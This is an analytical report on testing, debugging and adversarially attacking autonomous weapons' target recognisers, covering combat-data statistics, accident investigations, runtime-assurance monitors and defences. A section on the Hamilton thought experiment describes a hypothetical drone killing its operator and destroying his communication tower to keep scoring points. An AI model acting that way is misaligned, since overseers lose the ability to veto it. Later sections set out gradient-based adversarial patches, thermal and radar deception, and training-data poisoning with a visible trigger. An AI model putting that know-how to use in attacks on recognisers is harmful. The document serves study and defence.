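Defenders of early fielding argue that armies have always sent munitions to war after limited trials, and that combat then provides the large, realistic sample that no test range can. The Department of Defense accepts part of this argument. It writes that complete testing before deployment is often impossible, that many of the gravest failures are very rare, and that evaluation should therefore continue throughout a system's life. It also describes a hard case in which a system is in high demand for a coming operation and sending it now could save lives, but some conditions remain untested and the system has already misbehaved several times. Delay can also kill people, and requiring 30,000 clean trials of every weapon would leave soldiers without some that might protect them.

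Some older munitions are a closer precedent for autonomous weapons than others. A shell that falls short or fails to explode usually does so for a physical reason, such as a faulty fuze, and at much the same rate whoever the enemy is. A person also chose where to aim it. Radar-hunting munitions are a closer precedent because they select their own targets, but matching a radio signal is a narrower problem than recognising a truck by sight. Limited trials were more informative for these older munitions because engineers had stronger grounds for applying the results to new conditions.

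An army that launches 100 autonomous drones a day makes 3,000 attacks in a month. To apply the rule of three, though, someone must find out what each drone hit, and a weapon that works without a radio link often reports nothing. Suppose observers discover only one wrongful attack in ten. If p is the probability that an attack is wrongful, the chance that 3,000 attacks produce no known failure is (1 − p/10)^3,000. A record with no known failures then supports only the claim that the failure rate is below 1 in 100, and the army would need 30,000 such attacks to support a limit of 1 in 1,000. The missing reports are also not a random sample, because investigators can reach wreckage more easily on their own side of the front than on the other.

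Hit rates, such as the CSIS figures for drones that steer themselves to a chosen target, are not enough to show how well software chooses targets. An army would also need to know which targets a drone flew past and which objects it correctly left alone, but neither leaves wreckage to examine.

Combat data also go out of date, because the enemy changes its camouflage and tactics and engineers change the software in response. Sofia, Mendez and colleagues (2026), in *Software-Defined Defence*, observe that armed forces buy platforms over decades, while the software inside them must change within days or hours. Fast updates are a strength, and they have affected the outcome of battles in Ukraine. Strictly speaking, however, each new version of a recogniser has no test record (n = 0) unless its makers can show that the old record still applies. The Department of Defense suggests separating critical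 software from the rest, so that most updates do not require extensive retesting. This helps with a new map display but does little for the recogniser, which is critical software that engineers must change as the enemy adapts.

Finally, errors in combat can do harm that errors on a test range do not. If a weapon's true rate of wrongful attacks is 1 in 100, an army that learns this over 3,000 attacks will have made about 30 wrongful ones. How strongly this counts against early fielding depends on where the weapon is used. A wrong choice may only waste a munition at sea, far from shipping lanes, but it may kill a family on a road that civilians use.

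An army could avoid much of this by running the recogniser in the background on drones that people still aim. The recogniser would log what it would have attacked, and analysts would compare that with what the pilot chose and what the film later showed. This would test the recogniser on real scenes, against an enemy trying to hide, without its errors hurting anyone. The record would still underrepresent places where jamming keeps piloted drones away, which is where armies most want a weapon that can choose its own targets.

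## How are faults found and repaired in a weapon that makes its own decisions?

To repair a fault, engineers reproduce the failure, locate its cause, change the system, and check that the change has broken nothing else. This procedure works well for ordinary code. Locating the cause and checking the repair are much harder in a trained network, because no single line is wrong and any change may break something that used to work.

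### A fault in ordinary code

In February 2007, six American F-22 fighters reached the international date line and their computers crashed. Wood (2023), in *Rise of the Machines or Just a Routine Test?*, quotes a retired general as saying that the aircraft lost their navigation, fuel systems and part of their communications. The pilots got home. Part of the code apparently could not handle the change of date, and engineers soon fixed it.

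A simpler bug of the same kind shows how the repair works. Suppose a drone's software calculates how far east to fly by subtracting the drone's longitude from that of its next waypoint, counting east as positive and west as negative. The drone is at 179.9° east and the waypoint is just across the 180° meridian, at 179.9° west. The software computes −179.9 − 179.9 = −359.8, which sends the drone west almost all the way round the world instead of 0.2 degrees east.

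An engineer who has the flight log can reproduce this fault at a desk by entering the same two positions. She then steps through the program, comparing each value with what it should be, until she reaches the subtraction. She repairs it by adding 360 whenever the result is below −180 and subtracting 360 whenever it is above 180. She then reruns all the older tests, because another part of the program may already have been correcting for the bug, in which case the result would now be corrected twice. She also adds the failing case to the tests, so that they will catch the bug if it returns.

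The method works because the program always gives the same output for the same input, and because someone wrote each line for a reason that others can check.

### A fault in a trained network

Suppose a recogniser scores a farm tractor on snow at 0.96 as an enemy vehicle, above the firing threshold of 0.9. Engineers can easily reproduce the error if the drone saved the original frame and they still have the same version of the network. A compressed video may not be enough, because compression alters the pixels.

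The cause of a fault is hard to locate because, as Sparrow and colleagues point out, it is generally impossible to understand such software by following it line by line. A network that mistakes a tractor for a tank still does every multiplication correctly, using the same code as a perfect recogniser. Sparrow and colleagues discuss two incidents in which a Tesla in its semi-autonomous mode hit a stationary fire truck, and another in which an Uber test car killed a pedestrian. They ask whether the cause was broken hardware, defective software or a deliberate design choice. Similarly, a recogniser that sometimes flags tractors may not be malfunctioning, because its makers may have accepted such errors when they set a low threshold to avoid missing tanks.

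Engineers can investigate by altering the picture. If the same tractor scores 0.2 on grass and a hay baler scores 0.9 on snow, the snow is probably causing the high scores. They can then check whether the training pictures showed many armoured vehicles on snow but few farm machines.

Many engineers also use heat maps, which colour the parts of a picture that most affected the score, but these can mislead. If the map highlights the tractor's front loader, an engineer may conclude that the network mistook the loader for a gun barrel, when it was responding to the contrast between dark metal and white ground. The first explanation calls for more pictures of loaders and the second for more pictures of snow. The map is consistent with both because it shows which part of the picture affected the score, but not which feature of that part. Altering one feature at a time is a better test, although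 an altered picture may be so odd that the network's response to it means little.

To repair the fault, engineers might add several hundred pictures of tractors on snow and retrain the network. They can't patch this case alone, because the weights that respond to tractors also help to classify everything else, so retraining can introduce new errors while correcting old ones. Suppose the old version was right about 9,500 of 10,000 test pictures and the new one is right about 9,550. The new version may have corrected 250 old errors and made 200 new ones. If most of the new errors are misclassified ambulances seen from above, the repair has made the weapon more dangerous despite the higher score. Engineers therefore have to compare the two versions picture by picture, as well as run the fresh trials that any new version needs.

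The problem is worse in systems that keep learning while in use. The Department of Defense imagines a driverless vehicle that gets stuck on fallen branches and learns to avoid brown surfaces. Its operators might hardly notice until they needed it to cross brown ground. Over time, such a system can lose nearly all of its original training, which the department calls "catastrophic forgetting". Test results therefore describe the system only as it was when tested.

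Sometimes it is safer to leave the network unchanged and restrict the weapon, for instance by forbidding attacks on snow-covered farmland. Engineers can check such a rule much more easily than a retrained network, but the army then can't use the weapon in those places.

### Two accidents and their causes

Investigators of a real accident often start with damaged equipment, partial records and a popular theory. The Register's *US war robots in Iraq 'turned guns' on fleshy comrades* (April 2008) reported that armed American robots had turned on their own side and that the army had retired them from combat. The robots, known as SWORDS, were small remotely controlled ground vehicles with machine guns. The story was based on a remark by Kevin Fahey, an army official, that a gun had moved when nobody intended it to. Fahey also said that no gun had fired on its own.

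In the corrected account, reported by Gizmodo, a spokeswoman for the manufacturer, Foster-Miller, said that there had been only three uncommanded movements, caused by a loose wire, a broken solder joint and a burnt-out motor. *Armed Robots Still in Iraq, But Grounded (Updated)* (2008) gives her explanation of the motor incident, in which the robot switched off the overheating motor to protect it and then slid back down a slope. The army had not withdrawn the robots, but it kept them out of the fighting role they were built for. The manufacturer had reason to play down the faults, but its explanations are specific and ordinary, and SWORDS had no software that could choose a target. Fahey added a broader cause, consistent with these faults, saying that developers had skipped thorough engineering because the army wanted the robots urgently.

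The South African case was far deadlier. On 12 October 2007, eight anti-aircraft guns stood in a row, 20 metres apart, at the army's Lohatla training centre, firing at ground targets. The gun on the far right had a stoppage, and technicians repaired it while the others kept firing. When its crew resumed, the gun swung all the way to the left and fired along the line. Defence minister Lekota told parliament that it fired 15 to 20 rounds in under a second, killing nine people and injuring 15 (*M Lekota on accident during operation Seboka*, 2007). An early report in the Mail & Guardian had said that the gun fired hundreds of shells and emptied its magazine.

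Many people suspected software, because computers could aim these guns. Richard Young, a defence engineer, told ITWeb, a South African technology site, that he had seen such a gun go out of control several times in trials. He had also heard that its manufacturer, Oerlikon, had warned against fully automatic control. But Lekota said the crews had set the guns to manual that day, with the barrels clamped in position. According to Engadget's *Software glitch "unlikely" to blame for deadly cannon incident, expert says* (2007), a specialist from Jane's, the defence publisher, suggested instead that a jammed shell had gone off and sent the turret spinning.

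The board of inquiry found that the connection between a selector lever and the gearbox that turns the gun had broken, according to Semono (2008), in *Lekota*. It blamed neither software nor a jammed shell. Ten of the army's 48 guns of this type had sheared pins. A pin had already failed on a similar gun in another country, and Lekota said the manufacturer had never told South Africa. The police also found a mechanical error. Young still disagreed about negligence, telling Engelbrecht (2008), in *Software acquitted*, that end-stops seemed to be missing. End-stops keep a gun from turning outside a set arc and cut its power if it starts to.

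The sheared pins in other guns are strong evidence for the official finding, and "mechanical failure" is the best short explanation. That finding is compatible with Young's point about the end-stops, because a broken part can explain why the gun swung and a missing barrier would explain why the swing killed people. The government had completed the board's report but not published it, according to Mail & Guardian's *Row brews over Lohatla shooting report* (2008), so outsiders could not fully check the reasoning. An opposition politician was still demanding its release under a later minister, according to Politicsweb's *RELEASE LOHATLHA REPORT*.

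### Recording what the system decided

Unlike a broken pin, which investigators can find in the wreckage, a wrong classification leaves no trace unless the weapon recorded it. The Pentagon's 2025 guidebook therefore recommends "cognitive instrumentation", the kind of instruments that Sparrow and colleagues wanted.

In the tractor case, a useful log would contain the camera frame, the box drawn around the tractor, the label and score, the threshold in use, and the time of the attack command. If the label was "enemy vehicle", engineers would examine the recogniser. If the label was "tractor" and the drone attacked anyway, they would look for a bug in the rules that turn labels into actions. The Department of Defense expects such records to help distinguish coding errors from weak algorithms, inadequate training data and faulty sensors. It also warns that the records may not make an AI component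 understandable. For example, engineers could see from the log that the score was 0.96 and still not know why.

The volume of data is another difficulty. An uncompressed high-definition camera produces about 6 megabytes per frame, so at 30 frames a second a ten-minute flight fills about 112 gigabytes. Labels and scores for 20 objects in every frame might take less than 20 megabytes for the same flight. A sensible compromise is to keep all the labels and scores, but keep the images only for the few seconds before each decision.

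A drone that explodes on its target also destroys most of its records unless it transmits them first, which jamming may prevent. Engineers would then get complete logs mainly from drones that returned without attacking. These logs help engineers study missed targets but contain few wrongful attacks. If the computer survives, the enemy may recover it, as Ukrainian investigators did at Zaporizhzhia, so the records need encryption.

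### Causing failures on purpose and containing them

Engineers can find faults before they cause an accident through failure-path testing, in which they deliberately create the conditions that make parts of a system fail and check that it responds in a controlled way. They feed it invalid data, cut its network connection, limit its memory, or push a value past its limit. The Department of Defense wants the system to report the error, then recover or continue with reduced functions. Simulating a date line crossing in such a test could have exposed the F-22 bug on the ground.

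Testers of an autonomous weapon might black out its camera two seconds before impact, or send the operator's abort command at the same instant as the software's attack command. The second test looks for a race condition, a fault in which the result depends on which of two events the computer handles first. Engineers can automate these tests and repeat them after every update. But they can't list every way the weapon could fail, and a misclassified tractor triggers no fault alarm, because the camera works, the data are valid, and the recogniser returns a proper score.

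Code isolation, which keeps critical software such as flight control in its own compartment, reduces retesting and limits how far a failure can spread. On the F-22s, one problem with dates brought down several systems at once, which good isolation is meant to prevent. An article in War on the Rocks proposes isolated compartments on military platforms that can read live mission data but not alter it, so that engineers can try new programs there quickly. Isolation requires a modular design from the start, which takes time and money. It also stops crashes better than mistakes. If the recogniser wrongly identifies a target and sends "enemy vehicle, 0.96" to the firing software, the message still has a valid format and will cross the boundary between compartments.

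### A monitor with a fallback

Runtime assurance means placing a simple, checked monitor around a complex controller. The controller runs the weapon as long as the weapon stays within set limits. If the weapon is about to cross a limit, the monitor hands control to a simple backup. The Department of Defense describes this as a deterministic "wrapper", meaning it always responds to the same situation in the same way.

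The monitor has to act early enough for the backup to succeed. Suppose a drone must stay inside a box on the map. It flies at 30 metres per second and can brake at 5 metres per second squared.

- Distance flown between two checks, 0.1 seconds apart: 3 metres.
- Distance flown while the backup takes over, 0.5 seconds: 15 metres.
- Braking distance: 30² / (2 × 5) = 90 metres.
- Allowance for error in the measured position: 20 metres.

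The monitor must therefore take over at least 128 metres before the edge. If these figures are right and the monitor and brakes work, the drone stays in the box however badly its main software behaves. Because nobody has to understand the neural network to make this claim, runtime assurance is one of the most useful tools for autonomous weapons. It also lets testers try risky behaviour more safely.

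The guarantee covers only what the monitor can measure, such as position, height, time, number of attacks, and whether the operator has sent an abort command. The monitor can't check that the object ahead is an enemy truck, because it would then itself be a recogniser, with faults of its own. The Department of Defense adds that safe limits are hard to define when many variables matter at once, and that the monitor uses computing power and needs its own testing.

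The backup also has to be safe in the situation where it takes over. SWORDS protected its motor by switching it off, which would have been harmless on flat ground but wasn't on a slope. Unlike a delivery robot, which can usually stop and wait, a flying munition can't stop for long. If it holds fire, it must still return, crash somewhere empty or disarm itself.

Holding fire can also kill people, so engineers must weigh the harm from firing against the harm from holding fire when they choose the fallback, as they do when they set the firing threshold. Suppose a ship's gun detects an object, its sensors disagree, and the monitor steps in. There is a 20% chance that the object is a missile that would kill 50 sailors and an 80% chance that it is a friendly helicopter with four people on board. Holding fire results in 0.2 × 50 = 10 expected deaths, while firing results in 0.8 × 4 = 3.2, so the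 less deadly fallback is to keep firing.

The right fallback after a fault depends on the weapon. Holding fire is a good default for a drone hunting vehicles near civilians, because it will often get another chance to attack. For a ship's last defence, a simpler firing rule based on an object's speed and course might be better, with a person able to stop it. But firing by default can do more harm if the sensors fail near a busy airport, where most of the objects around the ship will be harmless.

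### When the objective is the fault

A system can do something terrible even when its code works and its training succeeds, because its designers rewarded the wrong thing. The best-known military example is a thought experiment described by Colonel Tucker Hamilton, who led the US Air Force's AI testing. A drone earned points for destroying enemy air defences, but its operator sometimes refused permission to attack, so it killed him. When its trainers told it not to do that, it destroyed the tower he used to communicate with it. On 1 June 2023, the Guardian reported this as a simulation that had taken place. The Air Force denied running any such simulation, and Hamilton explained that the scenario was hypothetical. Wood sets out both the story and its correction.

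The thought experiment's logic is sound, though it isn't evidence of how any real drone behaves. Suppose the drone gets 10 points for each of ten radars it destroys, and the operator vetoes three of the attacks. If the drone obeys, it scores 70. If it kills the operator first, it scores 100. The designers then add a 50-point penalty for killing him, which cuts that score to 50 and makes obeying the better choice. But destroying the tower carries no penalty, so the drone can still score 100 that way. Each patch closes one loophole, but the scoring still rewards the drone for finding others.

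A better repair is to give points only for attacks that the operator has approved, so that the drone gains nothing by silencing him. It might still learn to present doubtful targets in a way that wins his approval, so testers would have to check for that too. The risk arises in systems that choose sequences of actions to achieve a goal. An ordinary recogniser only scores pictures, so it can't fail in this way.

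Wood argues that a drone which attacked its operator in a simulation would be a reason to repair the drone, not to abandon autonomous weapons. Testing is meant to find such behaviour, and public outrage at every failure encourages developers to hide their failures. He imagines a manufacturer that knows of the F-22's bug and quietly keeps the aircraft away from the date line until a war requires them to cross it. This is a good argument for openness, but a weaker one against outside pressure. The South African army apparently never heard about the earlier pin failure, and nothing suggests that public outrage was the reason. A duty to report faults to every army that owns the weapon would address the problem more directly. Wood also accepts that developers should scrap a project if they cannot remove a danger or adequately reduce it.

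### Faults that appear only in groups

A drone that passes every test on its own can still fail in a group. Suppose a group of drones keeps a shared list of claimed targets so that no two attack the same one. If two drones update the list within 0.3 seconds of each other, one claim overwrites the other, and a later drone may attack a target that is already claimed.

If each drone makes its claim at a random moment in a one-minute window, any two drones will clash on about 1% of flights. Testers who fly two drones would need about 100 flights to expect a single clash. Twenty drones running the same code form 190 pairs, so they would average about two clashes per flight.

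Faults that depend on the timing of messages between drones are hard to reproduce. Adding a logging tool slows the software slightly, which may make the fault disappear while engineers are looking for it. If every drone stamps its records with a synchronised clock, engineers can replay the messages in order and then vary the delays in simulation. The repair may be small, such as making each drone wait for confirmation before it attacks. But this can create another fault, because the drones may all wait forever if jamming blocks the confirmation.

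### Wartime updates and AI-written code

In war, the whole repair cycle may have to fit into days or hours, and a delay can kill people just as a bad update can. Automated tests help, because a computer can rerun thousands of old cases overnight. Commanders can also update a few drones first and keep the old version ready in case they need it. If they update every drone at once, a single new fault becomes a common-cause failure.

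AI systems that write code make updates faster still. New Pentagon rules on them, set out in the Department of War's *Accelerated Mission Software* (2026), took effect on 8 September 2026. "Department of War" is the Trump administration's preferred name for the Department of Defense (Harper, *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development*, 2026). The rules encourage developers to use AI but class the code it generates as "unverified input". A person must review and approve any AI-generated change to safety-critical or security-critical functions. All AI-generated code must go through the same or similar review and security testing as human-written code, and developers remain accountable for it. They must also record which models, versions and important datasets they used, which would help engineers trace faults later.

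These rules are sensible, because a program that looks right can still contain the date-line bug, but their effect depends on the reviewers. Developers at a US Navy weapons centre in Dahlgren, Virginia, reject about 70% of AI-generated code before it reaches production, according to one of their managers in GovCIO Media's *Federal Developers Treat AI Like a Junior Engineer*. This suggests that they take review seriously, but the number of faults in the other 30% is unknown. If reviewers catch 90% of faults and AI triples the amount of code without changing its quality, three times as many faults get through. The coding tools can also introduce faults, and War on the Rocks describes an attack on one in July 2025 that failed only because of a typing error.

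The rules exclude software developed with research and prototype funding until it moves into acquisition or operational use. This gives experimenters freedom. A prototype drone would lose the exemption when an army sends it into combat, but by then its developers may have written much of the code without the required reviews. They would have to review it while the unit at the front waits for the drone.

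## How can an opponent make the machine misread what it sees?

An opponent can make a target recogniser misread a scene by altering what its camera, heat sensor or radar receives. The farm tractor in the last section scored 0.96 as an enemy vehicle because of the snow around it, which was there by chance. An opponent who learns of such a weakness can exploit it. He can also search for weaknesses that would never show up in ordinary scenes, using much the same mathematics that engineers use to train the network. Researchers call an input altered to cause such a mistake an adversarial example.

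### Why small changes can flip the answer

In *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues took pictures that a network classified correctly and searched for the smallest change that would produce a wrong label of their choice. They succeeded with every picture they tried. In one set of photographs, the network labelled every altered picture "ostrich", although people could hardly tell them from the originals.

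They also compared these changes with random noise on images of handwritten digits. When noise made the digits hardly readable, the network still read about half of them correctly. Changes designed to fool the network were roughly one-sixteenth as strong, and they made it misread every digit.

A year later, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, offered a simple explanation. Suppose a recogniser multiplies each of 1,000 inputs, all between 0 and 1, by a weight of either 1 or −1 and adds the results to get a number z. An attacker raises each input with a positive weight by 0.01 and lowers each input with a negative weight by 0.01. Each change raises z by 0.01, so together they raise it by 1,000 × 0.01 = 10. If z was −5, it is now 5, and the score given by the formula from the first section rises from 0.007 to 0.993.

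Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out. Their typical total is 0.01 × √1,000, or about 0.3, so random noise would have to be about 32 times stronger to have the same effect. This is why testers who vary a scene at random are unlikely to find an adversarial example.

In general, if n inputs have weights of average size m and the attacker shifts each input by ε, z moves by ε × m × n. An attacker can therefore change z a lot when a picture has millions of values, even if he changes each value very little.

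Real recognisers are not linear like this one, but Goodfellow and colleagues argued that they are close enough, because engineers choose nearly linear parts to make networks easier to train. An attacker can then use the formula

x' = x + ε · sign(∇L)

Here x is the original picture and x' the altered one. L is the loss, a number that measures how wrong the network's answer is. The gradient ∇L has one number for each value in the picture, showing how fast L would rise if that value rose. The sign function keeps only the plus or minus of each number. The attacker changes the picture to raise L and leaves alone the network's weights, which engineers adjust during training to lower L.

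Goodfellow and colleagues tried the formula on handwritten digits with ε = 0.25, and people could still read the altered digits easily. One network misclassified 89.4% of them, with an average confidence of 97.6%. A strict firing threshold would give little protection against errors like these, because many would have confidence scores above 0.9.

The explanation also accounts for another of Szegedy's findings, that a picture altered to fool one network often fools others. If networks trained for the same task learn similar weights, a change that raises a score in one network will tend to raise it in the others. The finding would be surprising if each adversarial example depended on a quirk of one network.

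### From a picture to a painted roof

In these experiments, the researchers changed numbers in a computer file. An opponent who can't reach the drone's computer has to change the object itself, with paint, paper, cloth or metal, and can't control how the drone's camera records it.

If the drone approaches from a different angle, the pattern moves across the picture and many of the carefully chosen changes are multiplied by the wrong weights. In the linear example, their effect would fall from 10 towards the 0.3 that random changes cause. Shade and fog also change the colours and contrast, and a printer can't reproduce every colour in the original design.

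A drone's camera captures less detail from farther away. Woo and Lee (2026), in *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, designed strips 25 pixels wide to lie on the ground around a car, and printed them 20 centimetres wide, so each pixel of the design was 8 millimetres across. If one pixel of a drone's camera covered 5 centimetres of ground, the strip would be 4 pixels wide in the picture, and its fine detail would disappear.

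An attacker can restore much of the effect by simulating the pattern at different angles, distances and brightness levels and having a computer adjust it until it works best on average. Suppose pattern A lowers z by 10 from one angle and has no effect from nine others, while pattern B lowers z by 4 from all ten. The average drop is 1 for A and 4 for B, so the computer selects B. If a drop of 3 is enough to hide the vehicle, A hides it from one of the ten angles and B hides it from all ten.

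Designers also penalise sharp changes of colour, which printing and distance would blur. Woo and Lee tested different penalties in simulation. With no penalty, their strips reduced the detector's confidence by 33%. A moderate penalty increased the reduction to about 80%, but with the strongest penalty the reduction was only 47%, because the pattern had become almost a single colour.

### Cars filmed from above

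Woo and Lee attacked YOLOv3, a widely used detector that they had retrained on overhead pictures of cars. They knew everything about the detector, including its weights. First they pasted their patterns into existing pictures. The detector's accuracy, on a standard measure where 100% is perfect, fell from 56% to 6% with a pattern on the car's roof and to 7% with strips around the car. The strips lowered its confidence by 86%, compared with 73% for the roof pattern.

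They then tested patterns printed on coated paper and placed on or around three real cars. Cameras filmed a side street from about 40 metres up and a car park from a drone at about 60 metres. This time the roof pattern worked better. On the side street, it reduced the detector's average confidence to between 20% and 34% of its normal level, while the strips reduced it to 43% in one test and only to 75% in another. Woo and Lee suggest that the roof pattern stays in view and moves with the car, while small errors in placing the strips spoil their effect.

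In the car park, the roof pattern cut the detector's confidence to between 21% and 75% of normal, depending on the car and the light, so it was unreliable even when its designers knew the detector's weights. The caption for these field results cites a 2022 paper by Du and colleagues, so the flights may be older than the publication date suggests.

Lower confidence hides a car only if the car's score falls below the threshold. A car that normally scores 0.95 would score about 0.19 at the strongest of these reductions and 0.71 at the weakest. A score of 0.71 passes a threshold of 0.5 but not one of 0.9, so an army that sets a high threshold to protect civilians also makes it easier for enemy vehicles to hide.

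Woo and Lee designed some of their patterns with simulated rain, snow, fog and changes of light. They concluded that this did not help, because these patterns lowered the detector's confidence less than the others in all six comparisons. But the same patterns lowered detection accuracy more in all six. With the strips, accuracy fell to 4.9% when the design included the simulation and 7.5% when it didn't. Their data therefore don't show whether designing for bad weather helps an attacker.

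### Heat cameras and radar

A heat camera records how strongly surfaces radiate, so printed colours matter much less. In *Physical Adversarial Examples for Person Detectors in Thermal Images*, Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2026) fixed squares of aerogel, a light insulating material, inside clothing. The squares appear black to a heat camera, while the clothing looks ordinary to the eye. They computed each square's position and angle using a three-dimensional model of a clothed person with heat patterns from day and night, indoors and outdoors.

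People then wore the clothing in front of real cameras. The attack succeeded 80.11% of the time indoors and 76.85% outdoors against YOLOv9, a newer detector. Squares placed at random succeeded 26.53% of the time indoors and 23.03% outdoors. Flat patterns usually work only when the camera is within about 50 degrees of straight ahead, but Zhu and colleagues designed theirs to work from every angle around the wearer.

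Fixed heat patterns work less well when their edges blur or their temperatures drift, according to *AdvDyn* (2026). The researchers built a panel of 24 cells, each of which can switch how strongly it radiates without changing temperature. An opponent could use such a panel to change the pattern as conditions change, but unlike a sheet of aerogel, it needs power and electronics.

The radar evidence is weaker because it comes from simulation. Synthetic aperture radar combines echoes from many points along a flight path into one picture, and works at night and through cloud and smoke. In *SAIPAS*, Lemeire, Law and colleagues (2025) simulated metal corner reflectors, which return radar signals strongly, on and around military vehicles, and used a computer to choose the reflectors' positions and angles.

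When the attacker knew the direction from which the radar would view the vehicle, the recogniser misclassified it up to 99.2% of the time. Four reflectors designed to work from every direction were less effective, causing misclassification 69.1% of the time. The rate was 40.7% with three reflectors and 82.2% with eight, though eight would take more work to install and be easier to notice.

Lemeire and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has physically demonstrated such an attack on a radar system. Their simulation leaves out radar shadows and signals that bounce between the vehicle and the reflectors. On a real vehicle, the best reflector positions might block moving parts or optical sensors, and the design becomes less effective if the vehicle moves relative to its background. Zhang, Qin and Wang (2026), in *Towards Physically Realizable Adversarial Attenuation Patch against SAR Object Detection*,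 criticise earlier radar attacks for neglecting physical limits. Their own method resembles electronic jamming, but they claim only that it has strong potential for physical use.

Some radar recognisers may have a simpler weakness. *SRAW-Attack* (2026) examined one with heat maps and found that its output depended more on the background than on the target. Heat maps can mislead, as the last section explained, but if these are right, the recogniser resembles the one that responded to snow around a tractor. An opponent might confuse it by moving his vehicles to different ground.

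### How much needs no mathematics?

The random patterns that researchers tested for comparison give a rough idea of what an opponent could achieve without calculating a pattern. In Woo and Lee's simulation, a random pattern on the roof reduced detection accuracy from 56% to 20%, and random strips reduced it to 27%. The calculated patterns reduced accuracy further, but most of the drop came from covering the roof with something that was rare in the detector's training data. Random squares of aerogel hid a person about a quarter of the time.

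With radar, by contrast, the recogniser made mistakes only 7.4% of the time when Lemeire and colleagues gave four reflectors random positions while keeping every side of the vehicle covered. Bright spots alone did little, so nearly all of the effect came from calculating where to put the reflectors.

An opponent with no access to the recogniser should therefore probably begin by covering his vehicles, as armies have always done. Calculated patterns become worth the effort when covering them is impractical, or when he wants the machine to make a particular mistake.

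An opponent could trick the machine into attacking something harmless. Zhu and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which researchers 3D-printed a turtle that a network classified as a rifle. In war, an opponent might mark worthless objects so that the other side wastes drones on them, or even mark a civilian bus to blame the other side for the deaths. The field tests on cars and clothing measured only how well people and vehicles could hide, so they do not show how often an opponent could cause such attacks.

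### What the opponent has to know or control

An opponent needs the network's weights to calculate the gradient ∇L exactly, and could get them from a captured drone. Ukrainian investigators were able to read the object-recognition code on a minicomputer recovered at Zaporizhzhia. If a drone's weights are also readable, its enemy can design patterns with full knowledge of the recogniser. Encryption makes the weights harder to read.

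An opponent who can run the recogniser but can't see its internals has to estimate the gradient. He submits a picture, changes one value slightly, and records how the score moves. In the linear example, 1,001 queries would reveal every weight, one for the original picture and one for each input. A colour picture with a million pixels has 3 million values, so in practice he would change whole blocks of pixels together, or vary only the position and shape of a patch. Zhu and colleagues mention earlier stickers and infrared blocks that researchers designed without access to a recogniser's internals. But the opponent needs a copy of the recogniser that he can query undisturbed, because he can't see the scores of a drone in flight.

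An opponent can avoid querying the machine's network by training a similar one and designing patterns against that. The results vary widely. When Szegedy and colleagues made altered digits for one network and gave them to another, the second network misclassified between 2% and 87% of them, depending on the pair. Lemeire and colleagues found that reflectors designed with one radar network fooled another 76.9% of the time, more often than they fooled the original. Reflectors designed with other networks lost much of their effect against a different network. An opponent can improve his chances by designing against several networks at once, as Zhu and colleagues did. His task is also easier if the army starts from a publicly available network, because he can start from the same one.

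The opponent's remaining option is to tamper with the training data, which researchers call poisoning. Suppose engineers train a recogniser on 20,000 pictures, and an opponent slips in 200 pictures of armoured vehicles with a yellow triangle and labels them as farm machines. The network may learn that a yellow triangle means "not a target". The opponent then paints triangles on his vehicles. Because he chooses this trigger before training, it can be large, simple and visible from far away, unlike the fragile patterns he would have to design after training.

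Ordinary tests would probably miss it. If no vehicle in the trials has a yellow triangle, the weapon can pass 3,000 trials without a failure and then ignore the first vehicle with a triangle that it meets in battle. Cruder poisoning, in which the opponent mislabels many pictures, is easier to catch because it lowers accuracy in ordinary tests.

An opponent must be able to reach the training data or alter a network that the engineers download and build on. Sofia and colleagues warn that open-source components, outside AI software and the systems that deliver updates have become critical routes for attack. Records of where each dataset came from help investigators trace a poisoned picture, but they offer little protection if nobody checks the pictures when they arrive. Fast wartime retraining leaves less time for those checks.

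### Do laboratory attacks survive in the field?

A sceptic can argue that the published tests overstate how well these attacks work. The researchers usually know the detector, choose the object and control much of the scene. Woo and Lee used a single type of detector and a few cars, and the design that worked best on the computer did not work best in the field. *Thermal Topology Collapse* (2026) tested cold patches worn outdoors with a camera on a tripod, whereas a diving drone shakes and its distance from the target changes with every frame. It also used detectors trained on only 1,011 examples of pedestrians, and a military recogniser might be trained on many more.

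Success rates are also hard to compare between studies, so a higher reported rate may not mean a more effective attack. Earlier infrared studies used inconsistent test protocols, according to *Unleashing the Representational Power of Fourier Shapes for Attacking Infrared Object Detection* (2026), which proposes a common set of measures.

The thermal clothing is the best evidence against the sceptic's view, because its success rate fell by only about three percentage points outdoors. But a weapon's camera takes many frames during an approach, and the outcome depends on how the weapon combines them. A simple estimate could assume that the clothing hides its wearer in 77% of frames and that the frames are independent.

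- If one detection in ten frames is enough to trigger an attack, the wearer escapes only about 7% of the time.
- If the weapon needs at least eight detections in ten frames, it attacks less than once in 1,000 approaches.

Real frames resemble each other, so the wearer would do better than in this example under the first rule and worse under the second. The example still shows why a laboratory success rate alone can't predict the result of an attack. The rule that requires eight detections is also the one engineers would choose to reduce false alarms.

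A sheet of printed paper is worth its price to an opponent even if it makes only three drones in ten miss a truck. If all the drones run the same network, the same sheet can protect every truck in the army, which makes this another form of common-cause failure. The sceptic is right about radar for now, since nobody has shown that radar attacks work outside a simulation. For cameras and heat sensors, the published tests are strong enough that an army should assume a competent opponent can hide some vehicles some of the time.

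### Defences and their costs

The most direct defence is adversarial training, in which engineers generate adversarial examples during training and teach the network the right answers. When Goodfellow and colleagues did this with handwritten digits, the error rate on altered digits fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. In their first attempt, the error rate on ordinary digits also fell, from 0.94% to 0.84%. Training on random noise barely helped, leaving the error rate on altered digits between 86% and 90%.

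This defence requires extra computing at every training step, because engineers must generate new examples against the current network. Goodfellow and colleagues also enlarged their network from 240 to 1,600 units per layer, which would matter on a small drone with limited computing power. When the trained network still made a mistake, its average confidence was 81%. They tested it against the same kind of attack that they had used in training, and the digits it classified are much simpler than battlefield scenes. For vehicles filmed from above, Woo and Lee recommend including physical patterns on and around the vehicle in the training, because small pixel changes alone may not prepare a network for a painted roof.

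A certified bound is a proof that no change below a certain size can alter the answer. In the linear example, changes of up to 0.01 per input can move z by at most 10. Such changes can't push a z of 12 below zero, but the engineers can't guarantee the same for a z of 5.

The guarantee covers only the kind of change assumed in the proof. A patch on a roof might affect just 50 of the 1,000 inputs but change each by as much as 1, which could move z by 50. Worst-case estimates are also too pessimistic for deep networks, because no single change can exploit every weight at once. Goodfellow and colleagues tried a training penalty based on such a worst-case estimate. Even a small penalty left the network with an error rate above 5% on its training pictures, which is high for a recogniser that must also work when nobody is attacking it.

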